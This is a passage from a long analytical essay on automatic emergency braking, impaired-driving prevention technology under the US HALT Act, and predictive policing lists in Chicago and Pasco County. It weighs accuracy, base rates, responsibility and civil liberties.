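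The argument has two limits. First, a driver travelling at 15 m/s who decides to brake 33 m from an obstacle will not press the pedal until about 15 m, so a machine that brakes at 30 m acts before someone who was going to stop in time. Waiting until close to 14 m avoids this. Second, drivers can steer. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds to move 2 m to the side at any speed. At 15 m/s it travels 13 m in that time, about the distance it needs to stop. At 30 m/s it travels 27 m but needs 56 m to stop, so a machine that brakes at the last point where the car can still stop in time may disrupt a driver's sensible plan to swerve.

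How late a machine can wait also depends on how hard it can manoeuvre, so a weaker machine has to take over while the person still has more of a choice. On a wet road that halves the braking, the last moment in the example moves from 14 m to 28 m. LeClair and colleagues note that autopilots in light aircraft generally pull less than 2 g. They consider it acceptable to intervene when a disoriented civilian pilot still has between 4 and 10 seconds to react, which would be intolerably early in a fighter.

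### What the braking systems achieve

The Air Force individually counts the F-16 crashes that its system prevents, but this is hard to do for cars, so researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found in 2017 that a collision warning alone cut the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead by 27%, while a warning with automatic braking cut it by 50%. As in the F-16, a system that only warns leaves many people unprotected.

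People may take more risks if they expect a system to rescue them. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much will fly more aggressively, and may even use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. They did not observe this in the 15 test pilots they interviewed. In cars, the crash figures already include any change in how people drive, so carelessness could have reduced the benefit but cannot have cancelled it. Braking at the last moment probably helps, because a violent stop just short of another car is unpleasant, and drivers would be less inclined to rely on it than on early, gentle braking.

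False positives are more dangerous on a road than in most of the sky because another vehicle may be close behind. *NHTSA* (Land Line, 2026), an article in a magazine for truck drivers, reports complaints that guardrails on bends and shadows under bridges had set off the brakes. US regulators have been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Eighteen complaints don't give a rate of false braking, because they don't show how many trucks braked correctly or how many drivers never complained.

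### The American mandate and its delay

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered carmakers to fit automatic braking to all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Most new cars already had some version of it. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026), a Reuters report in French, the 20 carmakers that had promised to install it voluntarily were fitting it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023.

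The rule demands much better performance. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

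On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and the existing dates stand until the agency adopts a final rule, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled. The agency says the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Land Line quotes another reason from the notice, that carmakers might be unable to certify their vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

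Automatic braking is harder at high speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 62 mph, a car with the same brakes needs 48 m to stop for a stationary vehicle, more than three times the distance in the example. Its sensors must correctly identify the obstacle from that far away, perhaps in the dark. If the manufacturer makes the system brake on weaker evidence, the car will avoid more crashes but also brake for more shadows. The carmakers' association, which has sued to block the rule, argues that the rule would make cars brake erratically. The association has an interest in a weaker rule, but the agency shares the concern enough to ask for data on false positives and the dangers of unexpected braking.

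CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The agency estimates that two model years without the required systems could eventually lead to about 720 deaths if carmakers made no improvements in the meantime. They probably will make some, so the actual number should be lower. The test results are a good reason to doubt that every car can meet the standard by 2029, but a weaker reason to postpone the whole standard, since cars might meet some of the requirements sooner than others.

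### Who answers for a wrong intervention

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was sitting at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming a human who had little control protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and run it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed the reactor had too much water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators were misled by a gauge linked to another tank. Managers had also ignored a recurring filter fault that helped start the accident.

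The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human mistakes, the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, so the disagreement is about how much their mistakes explain. Her critics can also argue that operators are trained and paid to take responsibility, and that if designers, managers and regulators all share the blame, each may escape it. That is a real risk and a reason to specify what each of them must answer for, but it doesn't make operators guilty of what they could not have known or prevented.

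Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. US accident investigators found that the software had determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the software did not alert her. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had prevented the car from making an emergency stop itself and left the braking to a driver who, 1.3 seconds before the impact, had almost no time to do it.

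Responsibility for an emergency braking failure should depend on the kind of failure. If a driver ignores a stopped car and the system does not brake, the driver could have acted at any point during the approach and remains responsible, much as if the car had no such system. The maker may share the blame if it exaggerated what the system could do. If the system brakes hard for a shadow, the maker should be responsible, because the driver has done nothing wrong and usually can't correct the error in time. In practice, someone else may be blamed. If a truck's system stops it for no reason and a car runs into it, the car's driver may appear to be at fault for following too closely.

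The proposal for light aircraft could put pilots in a similar position. LeClair and colleagues rely on alerts, emergency procedures and a manual disconnect to prevent an erroneous recovery from causing a crash. In clear daylight, a pilot can usually see that the ground is far away. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments to work out whether the recovery is a mistake, possibly within seconds. The pilot could crash by disconnecting a correct recovery or by failing to disconnect a wrong one, and an investigator could record either crash as pilot error.

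## Cars that would refuse to move for an impaired driver

A car that refused to move for a drunk driver would act before the journey began, unlike automatic emergency braking, and at that point a crash might be an hour away or might never happen. In 2021 the US Congress ordered regulators to require such technology in new cars. The regulators have not yet proposed a rule, mainly because no sensor is accurate enough.

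A car that refuses to move for an impaired driver acts on a prediction that the person will drive while impaired, which is almost certain if they are drunk and have just pressed the start button. It is much harder to predict whether the trip would kill anyone. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the road safety regulator's February report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. It also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. That is roughly one death for every 10,000 episodes, so even a flawless sensor would mostly stop trips on which nobody would have died. The case for stopping these trips is that they are far riskier than sober ones, and that driving drunk is an offence even if nobody is hurt.

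### What the law asks for

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law is better known as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, and its full name honours the Abbas family of Michigan. According to *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, a driver whose blood alcohol was almost four times the legal limit killed five of them in January 2019 as they drove home from a holiday. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost her sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces, began campaigning for the law.

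The law allows three kinds of technology. The first monitors how a person drives to identify whether they may be impaired. The second detects whether their blood contains at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre, the legal limit in most US states. The third combines the two. Whichever a carmaker uses must be accurate and must "prevent or limit" driving when it detects impairment or alcohol at that level. It must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action by the people in the car, so a driver would not have to blow into a tube.

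NHTSA was supposed to issue a final rule by November 2024. The law allows up to three more years if no standard can meet the usual legal requirements for vehicle safety rules. One requirement is that a manufacturer must be able to know for certain whether its car will pass. For such testing, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with breath or touch sensors to try the device on. As of 24 October 2026, the agency had not proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

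Even Blaze Media, which is critical of the mandate, points out that the law creates no remote switch. Opponents nonetheless often call the technology a "kill switch", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has suggested that the government would control people's cars. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving says that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share driver data. But not authorising this is weaker than forbidding it, so drivers' privacy would depend on what the eventual rule says.

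### What each sensor infers

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the rulemaking, describes four main candidates.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it infers | Some weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath | Alcohol and carbon dioxide in the air near the driver | Alcohol in the driver's breath, and so in the blood | Mouthwash, or alcohol spilled on clothing |
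| Touch | Infrared light reflected from the skin of the hand | Alcohol in the small blood vessels under the skin | Gloves; a sober passenger could press the button |
| Camera | Gaze, eyelids, pupils, position of the head | That something is wrong with the driver | Sunglasses; tired people look similar |
| Driving pattern | Steering, speed, braking, position in the lane | That something is wrong with the driving | Works only once the car is moving |

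The breath sensor needs the carbon dioxide reading because cabin air dilutes the driver's breath before it reaches the sensor. If the carbon dioxide is at a tenth of its level in undiluted breath, the sensor multiplies its alcohol reading, and any error in it, by ten. In the version that some US states are trying out in their own vehicles, the driver has to puff towards the sensor, which avoids much of this difficulty but means the sensor isn't passive. A touch sensor in the start button could count as passive because the driver has to press the button anyway.

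Cameras and driving patterns reveal impairment less directly. Drunk drivers wander more within their lane, but so do some other drivers, and automatic lane-keeping hides the wandering. In simulator research at the University of Iowa, programs designed to detect drunk drivers occasionally flagged drowsy drivers who had drunk nothing. A drowsy driver may respond to a warning by taking a break, while a drunk driver may ignore it or drive more recklessly, so misidentifying the impairment may lead to the wrong response.

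Measuring alcohol directly is the most advanced approach, but NHTSA reports that no production car can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit. Miguel Perez, a biomedical engineer at Virginia Tech, says in WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026) that the sensors have improved a good deal but still can't detect impairment precisely enough.

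### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

The February 2026 report calls current technology's error rate near the legal limit "unacceptably high". It says even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including both sober drivers the technology stops and impaired drivers it misses. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to that accuracy.

The report bases its warning on an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. An error on one trip in 1,000 would make 227 million errors, well above the agency's range, and the report states no assumption that would explain the difference. The range may reflect an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which gives 22.7 million. Steven Bradbury, then at the Heritage Foundation and earlier acting US transport secretary, had used that rate and the same number of trips in *Comments for the Record* (2024), where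 he told the agency to expect millions of disrupted journeys. The range may instead reflect an assumption that only a tenth of trips would be in cars with the technology, as might happen in the first years of a mandate. Without an assumption of this kind, the range is too low. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reports that Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, spoke of nearly a billion trips a day and a possible million false positives, which is closer to one error in 1,000 trips.

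Nearly all the errors would be false positives, because nearly all trips are sober. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 1 trip in 500 is impaired and that the system is right 99.9% of the time about both sober and impaired drivers. Out of a million trips:

1. 2,000 are impaired, and the system stops 1,998 of them.
2. 998,000 are sober, and the system wrongly stops 998 of them.
3. It stops 2,996 drivers altogether, of whom 998, or one in three, are sober.

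If *p* is the share of trips that are impaired and *a* is the accuracy, the general formula is

$$P(\text{sober} \mid \text{stopped}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a) + p\,a}$$

When few trips are impaired, even a very accurate system can stop more sober drivers than impaired ones. The agency's figures show 127 million impaired episodes among 227 billion trips, or about 1 in 1,800. At that rate, if the system wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000 sober trips, nearly two out of three stopped drivers would be sober. For only one in ten to be sober, it could wrongly stop no more than about 1 in 16,000 sober trips. The estimate of 127 million is rough because it depends on what people admit in surveys. If the true number is higher, a smaller share of stopped drivers would be sober.

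The calculation also treats errors as equally likely at every alcohol level, when they would be most common near the limit. The December 2024 edition of NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* counts it as a false positive if the system stops someone who has been drinking but is under the limit. If a sensor's readings typically vary by 0.01 either way (one standard deviation), it would stop a driver at 0.07 about 16% of the time but would almost never stop someone who had drunk nothing. Some of the drivers the calculation counts as sober would therefore have had a few drinks, and many people will find their complaint less pressing.

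In 2024, NHTSA raised one way to reduce the problem, which is to have the technology at first stop only drivers at 0.15 or above. Most of the people the same sensor stopped by mistake would then be at about 0.14, which is still over the legal limit. The driver who killed the Abbas family, at almost four times the limit, would have been far above either threshold. A second measurement could also help, but only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Repeating a breath test won't clear someone whose coat smells of spilled wine, but a touch sensor might.

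### Lives saved and drivers stranded

Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on advanced impaired driving prevention technology ANPRM* (2024) cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that technology that detects impairment passively and accurately could save more than 10,000 lives a year, about a quarter of all US road deaths. The benefit would grow slowly as new cars replaced old ones. Abbas Taylor told the Associated Press that when carmakers say they need more time, bereaved families hear "More people need to die before we're willing to fix this."

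In its comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2024) also argues that a requirement should come before the technology is finished, because it would give companies a reason to finish the work. NHTSA has acknowledged that it may require equipment that is not yet ready when it issues a standard. The institute's argument is a good one for setting a date and an accuracy target. It is weaker for putting today's sensors into every car, since a requirement can speed up research but cannot guarantee that it succeeds.

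Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, tried to remove the law's funding, but the House of Representatives rejected his amendment by 268 votes to 164 in January 2026. Massie imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, warned that false positives on even 1 trip in 10,000 could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. If every car had the technology, the number would be about 62,000. In its full comment (Auto Innovators, 2024), the alliance adds that people who never drink before driving make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate the inconvenience.

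Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, or just under three a day, could expect one wrongful stop a year at 99.9% accuracy and one in ten years at 99.99%. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does. NHTSA values each death at about $14.1 million, so preventing 10,000 deaths a year would be worth $141 billion, or about $620 for each of 227 million wrongful stops. On this rough calculation, a system that was 99.9% accurate would be worthwhile if the average wrongful stop did less than $620 of harm. The calculation leaves out injuries prevented, the price of the equipment, and any deaths that wrongful stops caused. If the car let the driver try again after a minute, most wrongful stops would do far less harm than that, though a few could be disastrous.

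The risks of this technology depend largely on when the car intervenes. Massie's example is a strong objection to systems that detect impairment from how people drive, but it doesn't apply to a breath or touch sensor that checks the driver before the car moves, because no swerve has happened yet. NHTSA warns that stopping a car in its lane could cause another vehicle to hit it, and the insurers' institute would rather prevent an impaired trip than interrupt one. Bradbury, who opposes any mandate for now, points out that the law allows the agency to limit itself to systems that measure alcohol and prevent the car from starting. Such a system would miss people who drink while driving, but it would avoid the most dangerous kind of false positive, which is stopping a sober driver's car in traffic.

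A car that refuses to move for an impaired driver could strand people. In a 2024 notice, NHTSA gives the example of a camper who has been drinking when a wildfire approaches, and asks whether cars should have an emergency override. Drunk drivers with no emergency would use it too. An override that limited the car to a low speed would let the camper escape many fires and be of little use for a long drive home, but a slow car can still kill a pedestrian. Refusing to start has risks even when the sensor is right, because the driver may set off on foot along a dark road.

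Surveys suggest that most Americans accept the idea. In a survey by Johns Hopkins University researchers that NHTSA cites, 63.4% supported the law. Bradbury doubts that people would answer the same way if the questions described cameras watching them throughout the journey. That is reasonable, but 64.9% also agreed that all new cars should have an automatic sensor to stop anyone over the limit from driving.

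### Making an offence impossible

The law against drunk driving has so far worked mainly by threatening punishment, so people can still break it. The HALT Act would remove that option. The law professor Michael Rich calls such measures "impossibility structures", and his test case in *Should we make crime impossible?* (2013) was the American research programme on breath and touch sensors. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the wider term "technological management". His paper *In the year 2061* (2015) predicts that by that year it will be a major way of regulating people, alongside legal, moral and social rules. He describes it as non-normative, meaning that it limits what people can do, as an engine that cannot exceed the speed limit would, rather than prescribing what they ought to do. *Is code destined to supersede law* cautions against exaggerating how new this is in principle, and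 a locked door also works by physically preventing an act.

One drawback Rich lists is that prevention also stops crimes that would do good. Suppose a woman has drunk three glasses of wine at a remote cabin when her husband has a heart attack, and no ambulance can reach them in time. If the law only punishes drunk driving, she can drive him to hospital and plead necessity afterwards, a defence many legal systems would accept. If the car won't move, she can't take him. Such emergencies are rare, and drunk people are poor judges of whether they are in one, which is a reason to restrict an override rather than omit it.

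Drivers might also lose credit for doing the right thing. A man who leaves his car outside a bar and pays for a taxi deserves some credit if he could have driven home. If the car would have refused to start, he seems only to have accepted that he couldn't drive it. Frankfurt's argument about Black and Jones is one reply. If the man took the taxi because he didn't want to endanger anyone, and gave no thought to the sensor, then the sensor played no part in his decision and he deserves as much credit as he would without it.

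The greater danger is that people will stop deciding for themselves whether they are fit to drive. In *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich asks how much we should value the freedom to make a wrong choice when its consequences can be awful. NHTSA has a more practical concern, that drivers who have drunk something but are below the 0.08 limit may conclude that they are safe to drive because the car starts, even though alcohol affects driving below that level. They would then be relying on the car for a judgement they used to make themselves, although the car would check only whether they were over the limit.

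Massie's best-known complaint is that a dashboard should not be "judge, jury, and executioner". Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* reports his objection that a driver would have no recourse after a wrong decision and no clear way to regain use of the car. A sensor may rely on one measurement, with no chance for the driver to explain. A police officer who suspects drunk driving considers the person's driving, appearance, speech and performance on sobriety tests, as well as any breath reading, and a court can hear the driver's side before it imposes a penalty.

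Defenders can answer that refusing to move is not a penalty, since it carries no fine or criminal record and ends when the driver sobers up. A police officer who finds a drunk person about to drive away also stops them first and leaves the hearing for later. This seems right for people who are drunk. But a sober person whose car wrongly refuses to move has lost the use of it through somebody else's mistake, and has no officer to reason with. A quick retest with a different sensor would be the closest substitute for a hearing, and would help that person more than a right to complain to the manufacturer the following week.

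Rich also worries that impossibility structures stifle discussion of the rules they enforce. When people break a law, prosecutors, juries and journalists get a chance to ask whether the law is a good one. Utah has lowered its alcohol limit to 0.05, and NHTSA has asked whether cars should use a limit below 0.08 or adjust to local law. If cars did either, a software change could alter what millions of people can do, with no defendant to contest it. Legislators could address this worry by setting the limit themselves and requiring a public vote to change it.

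The simplest reply to all these objections is that nobody has a right to drive drunk. NHTSA says that driving is a privilege, and that it has received letters from people who believe otherwise. Rich agrees that people have no right to commit crimes, but argues in *The Perfect Non-Crime* (2012) that perfect prevention threatens freedom of thought, including the freedom to think about committing a crime, and that this threat is too great for most offences. His objection has less force against an alcohol sensor, which measures a chemical and does not detect thoughts. Drunk driving is also unusually well suited to prevention, because the limit is a number, the victims are often other people, and there are few good reasons to break the law.

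But the reply applies only to drunk drivers. Nobody has a right to steal, yet few people would accept a search of every shopper at the door. To catch 127 million impaired trips a year, sensors would have to check 227 billion trips. Bradbury objects that law-abiding people would lose some freedom and privacy because others behave recklessly. Sobriety checkpoints already impose on law-abiding people in this way, since police stop drivers without particular reason to suspect them, but a driver meets them only occasionally. A sensor that deletes its reading at once and rarely makes a mistake would impose very little on sober people, whereas a camera that records the whole journey would impose a good deal even if it never stopped anyone by mistake.

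### The interlock that follows a conviction

American courts already order some people to use a breath interlock, a device the driver blows into that keeps the engine off if the breath contains more than a set amount of alcohol. The usual setting is 0.02, well below the legal limit for driving. According to NHTSA's 2024 notice, 44 states require interlocks for repeat offenders, drivers with very high alcohol levels, or everyone convicted of drunk driving. The notice cites research that found laws requiring interlocks reduced the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes. The American motoring organisation AAA includes interlocks for all offenders among the ten measures it recommends to states in its *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026).

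Most objections to the HALT Act are weaker here. The driver has had a hearing, and the restriction responds to something they did. The device isn't passive, so they know when it is testing them. Detection is also easier, since the device only has to find a small amount of alcohol and does not need to tell 0.07 from 0.09.

The base rate is more favourable too. The table applies 99.9% accuracy to a million trips at three base rates: an invented figure for people with convictions, the illustrative rate used earlier, and a rate from NHTSA's numbers.

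| Share of trips that are impaired | Impaired drivers stopped | Sober drivers stopped | Share of stopped drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 49,950 | 950 | 2% |
| 1 in 500 | 1,998 | 998 | 33% |
| About 1 in 1,800 | 559 | 999 | 64% |

The number of sober drivers stopped hardly changes, but a stopped driver is more likely to be impaired, because the court has selected people who are more likely to drive drunk. This selection also means that an interlock does nothing to prevent a person's first offence or to stop the many drunk drivers whom the police never catch. A sensor in every car would also treat people more equally in one respect, since it would respond to the driver's present condition regardless of their record, unlike a police list of people expected to commit crimes.

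Some drivers may accept the technology without a conviction or a mandate. The insurers' institute plans to add features that address impaired driving and other risky behaviour to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding information about them to its own consumer ratings. A buyer who chose such a car, and could have the sensor removed on a few days' notice, would control the car's power to refuse to move, like Pettit's Andrea with the key to her alcohol cupboard. But the people most likely to drive drunk may be the least likely to volunteer.

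## Police lists of people expected to commit or suffer violence

To list people who may commit or suffer violence in the coming months or years, police have to rely on predictions, whereas an alcohol sensor measures a driver's state when they want to set off. The police base these predictions on records of arrests and injuries and on who people associate with. Chicago's police used such predictions from 2012 to 2019, for most of that time under the name Strategic Subject List.

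### What went into the Chicago score

*Predictions put into practice* (2016), an evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes the version that the police tried out in 2013. That version estimated a person's risk of dying in a homicide, not of committing one. Its only two inputs were the person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims, based on whom the police had arrested together. Suppose officers arrested Marcus with Dan, and someone later murdered Dan. Marcus then had a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If officers had also arrested Luis with Marcus on another occasion, Luis had a second-degree link. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Apart from the arrests that created the links, nothing Luis had done affected his score.

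Headquarters planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each police district, plus everyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. Its staff then used other intelligence to change the selection, and in March 2013 they sent district commanders a list of 426 names.

Later versions worked quite differently. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the fifth version.

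| | Version 1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicted | Dying in a homicide | Being the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months |
| What it used | Links to homicide victims through shared arrests | Age at latest arrest; arrests for violence, weapons and drugs; past injuries from shootings and assaults; gang affiliation; whether involvement in crime was rising or falling |
| Whom it covered | 426 people on the list | 399,412 people with a score in July 2018 |

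Version 5 gave a score to everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence. Someone with a gunshot wound and no arrests got no score, because the department had no identification number for people it had never arrested. An arrest counted in full even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person.

### Visits, warnings and closer attention

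Commanders received the 2013 list with almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. In seven districts, officers went looking for listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact if they noticed a listed person, and the other five combined the two approaches. The researchers also watched 48 presentations in which commanders accounted for their work to headquarters. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them.

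In one district, the commander or a colleague, together with someone from a charity that helps former offenders, visited people on the list or their families and warned that the listed person was at heightened risk of being killed. The department later used the scores to help choose people for similar visits elsewhere, which were meant to connect them with social services. But according to the Inspector General, these visits also carried a threat of harsher charges after a later arrest, even for people who had never been convicted of anything.

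The scores were also used beyond these visits. Officers began to mention them in arrest reports in 2015, all police staff could look them up, and the department shared them with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. One district commander guessed that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's records listed 16.3% as confirmed gang members.

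### What the RAND evaluation found

To find out whether the list did any good, Saunders and colleagues needed to know what would have happened to the same people without it. The department would not choose listed people by lot, which would have given the cleanest comparison. But some people with high scores had stayed off the list, partly because headquarters had used its discretion and partly because some districts had more high scorers than others. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave each of them a weight:

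$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the police would list someone with that person's score, age, arrests and other recorded characteristics. An unlisted person with a *p* of 0.8 counts as four people, and one with a *p* of 0.1 counts as a ninth of a person. The weighted comparison group therefore consists mainly of people who closely resemble those on the list, and it provides about as much information as 273 unweighted people would. Listed people still had somewhat higher scores, so the researchers adjusted for that separately.

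The table shows how the listed people fared over the next year. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group, and *p* is now the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| Outcome | Ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
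| Any recorded contact with the police | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The police paid more attention to listed people, but there is no sign that this made them safer. However, the study could not have detected a moderate benefit, because only three of the 426 died in a homicide that year. The margin of error for the effect on their risk of being killed runs from a fall of about 70% to almost a fourfold rise. The city had 405 homicides in the period, so even a perfect response to the list would have prevented very few of them. Homicides across the city did fall after the police introduced the list, but the researchers found a fall at least as large when they tested each of the previous six months as a false start date.

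The increase in arrests for shootings is harder to explain. Nine listed people were arrested, compared with five in the matched group, so a handful of cases could change the result. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects. If that explains the increase, the list may have helped to solve shootings, which would be a benefit, though not the one the police had promised. It would also mean that officers looked for suspects among people listed as likely victims. The police attention may instead have provoked more violence. Saunders and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out, partly because the records give no date for four of the nine shootings.

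### Why Chicago stopped

The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. The department had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models but had made no plan to continue without them. In August 2019 it still did not have a copy of the model, which belonged to a research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology.

The Inspector General also found the scores unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so nothing a person did during that time could raise or lower their score. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its study of version 1, the department replied that it was already using version 5.

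### Pasco County

*Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), describes how Sheriff Chris Nocco's office in Pasco County, Florida, chose what it called "prolific offenders". People gained points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if it led to no conviction. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of candidates, and analysts picked about 100 of them.

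Deputies then visited these people at home, making more than 12,500 checks in five years. The programme covered almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies went to the home of 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki at least 21 times in about four months, although his only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend and he already had a probation officer. The sheriff's office said that he belonged to a gang, which he and his mother denied.

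When families did not cooperate, deputies looked for breaches of local property rules. A former deputy summed up the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Deputies fined one mother $2,500 for keeping chickens, and a former corporal said his team would measure the grass outside people's homes.

The sheriff's office replied that the reporters had chosen extreme examples, and that burglaries and thefts had fallen since the programme began. McGrory and Bedi found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the seven largest neighbouring police areas, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. That comparison undermines the sheriff's claim of success, though it doesn't prove that the visits caused the rise in violence. Of the 21 families the reporters interviewed, two had welcomed the help with a troubled teenager and one father did not mind the checks.

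Four residents sued the sheriff in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for individual liberty. Dalanea Taylor was on the office's list, and the other three were parents of people on it. One of the parents, Robert Jones, told FOX 13 News that deputies had visited his home hundreds of times in a year (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*).

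In its *Order* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to decide most of the case without a trial. The judge found nothing unconstitutional in the written policies, which do not state that the checks are meant to intimidate. Whether the checks were unconstitutional in practice depended on disputed facts, such as how often deputies came, what they intended and whether residents felt free to end the conversation. The judge rejected the broadest claim, that the programme was so unjustifiable as to "shock the conscience".

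The parties settled in December 2024, just before the trial. The plaintiffs received $105,000, and the sheriff promised not to return to a similar system of listing people and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion. The settlement acknowledges that checks on the plaintiffs went beyond the ordinary permission to knock on a door and interfered with family life, but it also records that the sheriff denies liability. *Case Closed*, the Institute for Justice's announcement (Wilson, 2024), is therefore too strong in presenting the settlement as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution in three ways. The sheriff's office had already replaced the programme in January 2023 with one for "focused offenders", which, according to the court, uses no objective scoring and still allows checks, though not random ones.

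### When nobody can see what would have happened

The sheriff could point to every quiet month as a success and every arrest as proof that the list was accurate. Once police act on a prediction, nobody can observe what the person would have done if left alone. The learning thermostat has a mild form of this problem, because its owner stops touching the dial once the house is always warm. The problem is much worse for a police list, because police intervention can cause the event the list was supposed to predict.

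The following numbers are invented. Three towns each list 100 people and visit them for a year. For simplicity, suppose the police catch everyone who commits a serious offence.

| | Town A: visits prevent crime | Town B: visits change nothing | Town C: visits create arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have committed a serious offence if left alone | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Commit one despite the visits | 10 | 10 | 2 |
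| Arrested only because of the visits | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total arrested | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Not arrested | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False positives | 70 | 90 | 98 |

All three police chiefs see that ten people on their list were arrested and ninety were not. Each can say that the ten arrests show the list was right and that the other ninety people show the visits worked. The visits prevented 20 offences in Town A but none in Town C, where eight of the ten arrests that seem to confirm the list are false positives. Those eight people might have been arrested for arguing with a deputy during a visit or for not paying a fine for long grass.

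Comparing the listed people in each town with 100 similar people whom the police left alone would show the difference, because 30 of the comparison group would offend in a place like Town A, 10 in one like Town B and 2 in one like Town C. In practice, the comparison also depends on what the researchers count. Police find more offences where they look harder, so a listed group can have more arrests without having committed more crimes. Gunshot wounds and deaths are better measures because they are usually discovered even if no officer was watching. The Chicago results on victims are therefore more informative about safety than the results on arrests.

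Arrests that result from police attention can also feed back into the score. Suppose two neighbours each commit one minor offence a year, but only one of them is on the list. The police detect 40% of the listed neighbour's offences and 10% of the other's. After five years, the listed neighbour will average two arrests and the other half an arrest. A score based on arrests will make the listed neighbour look far more dangerous, although the two have behaved identically.

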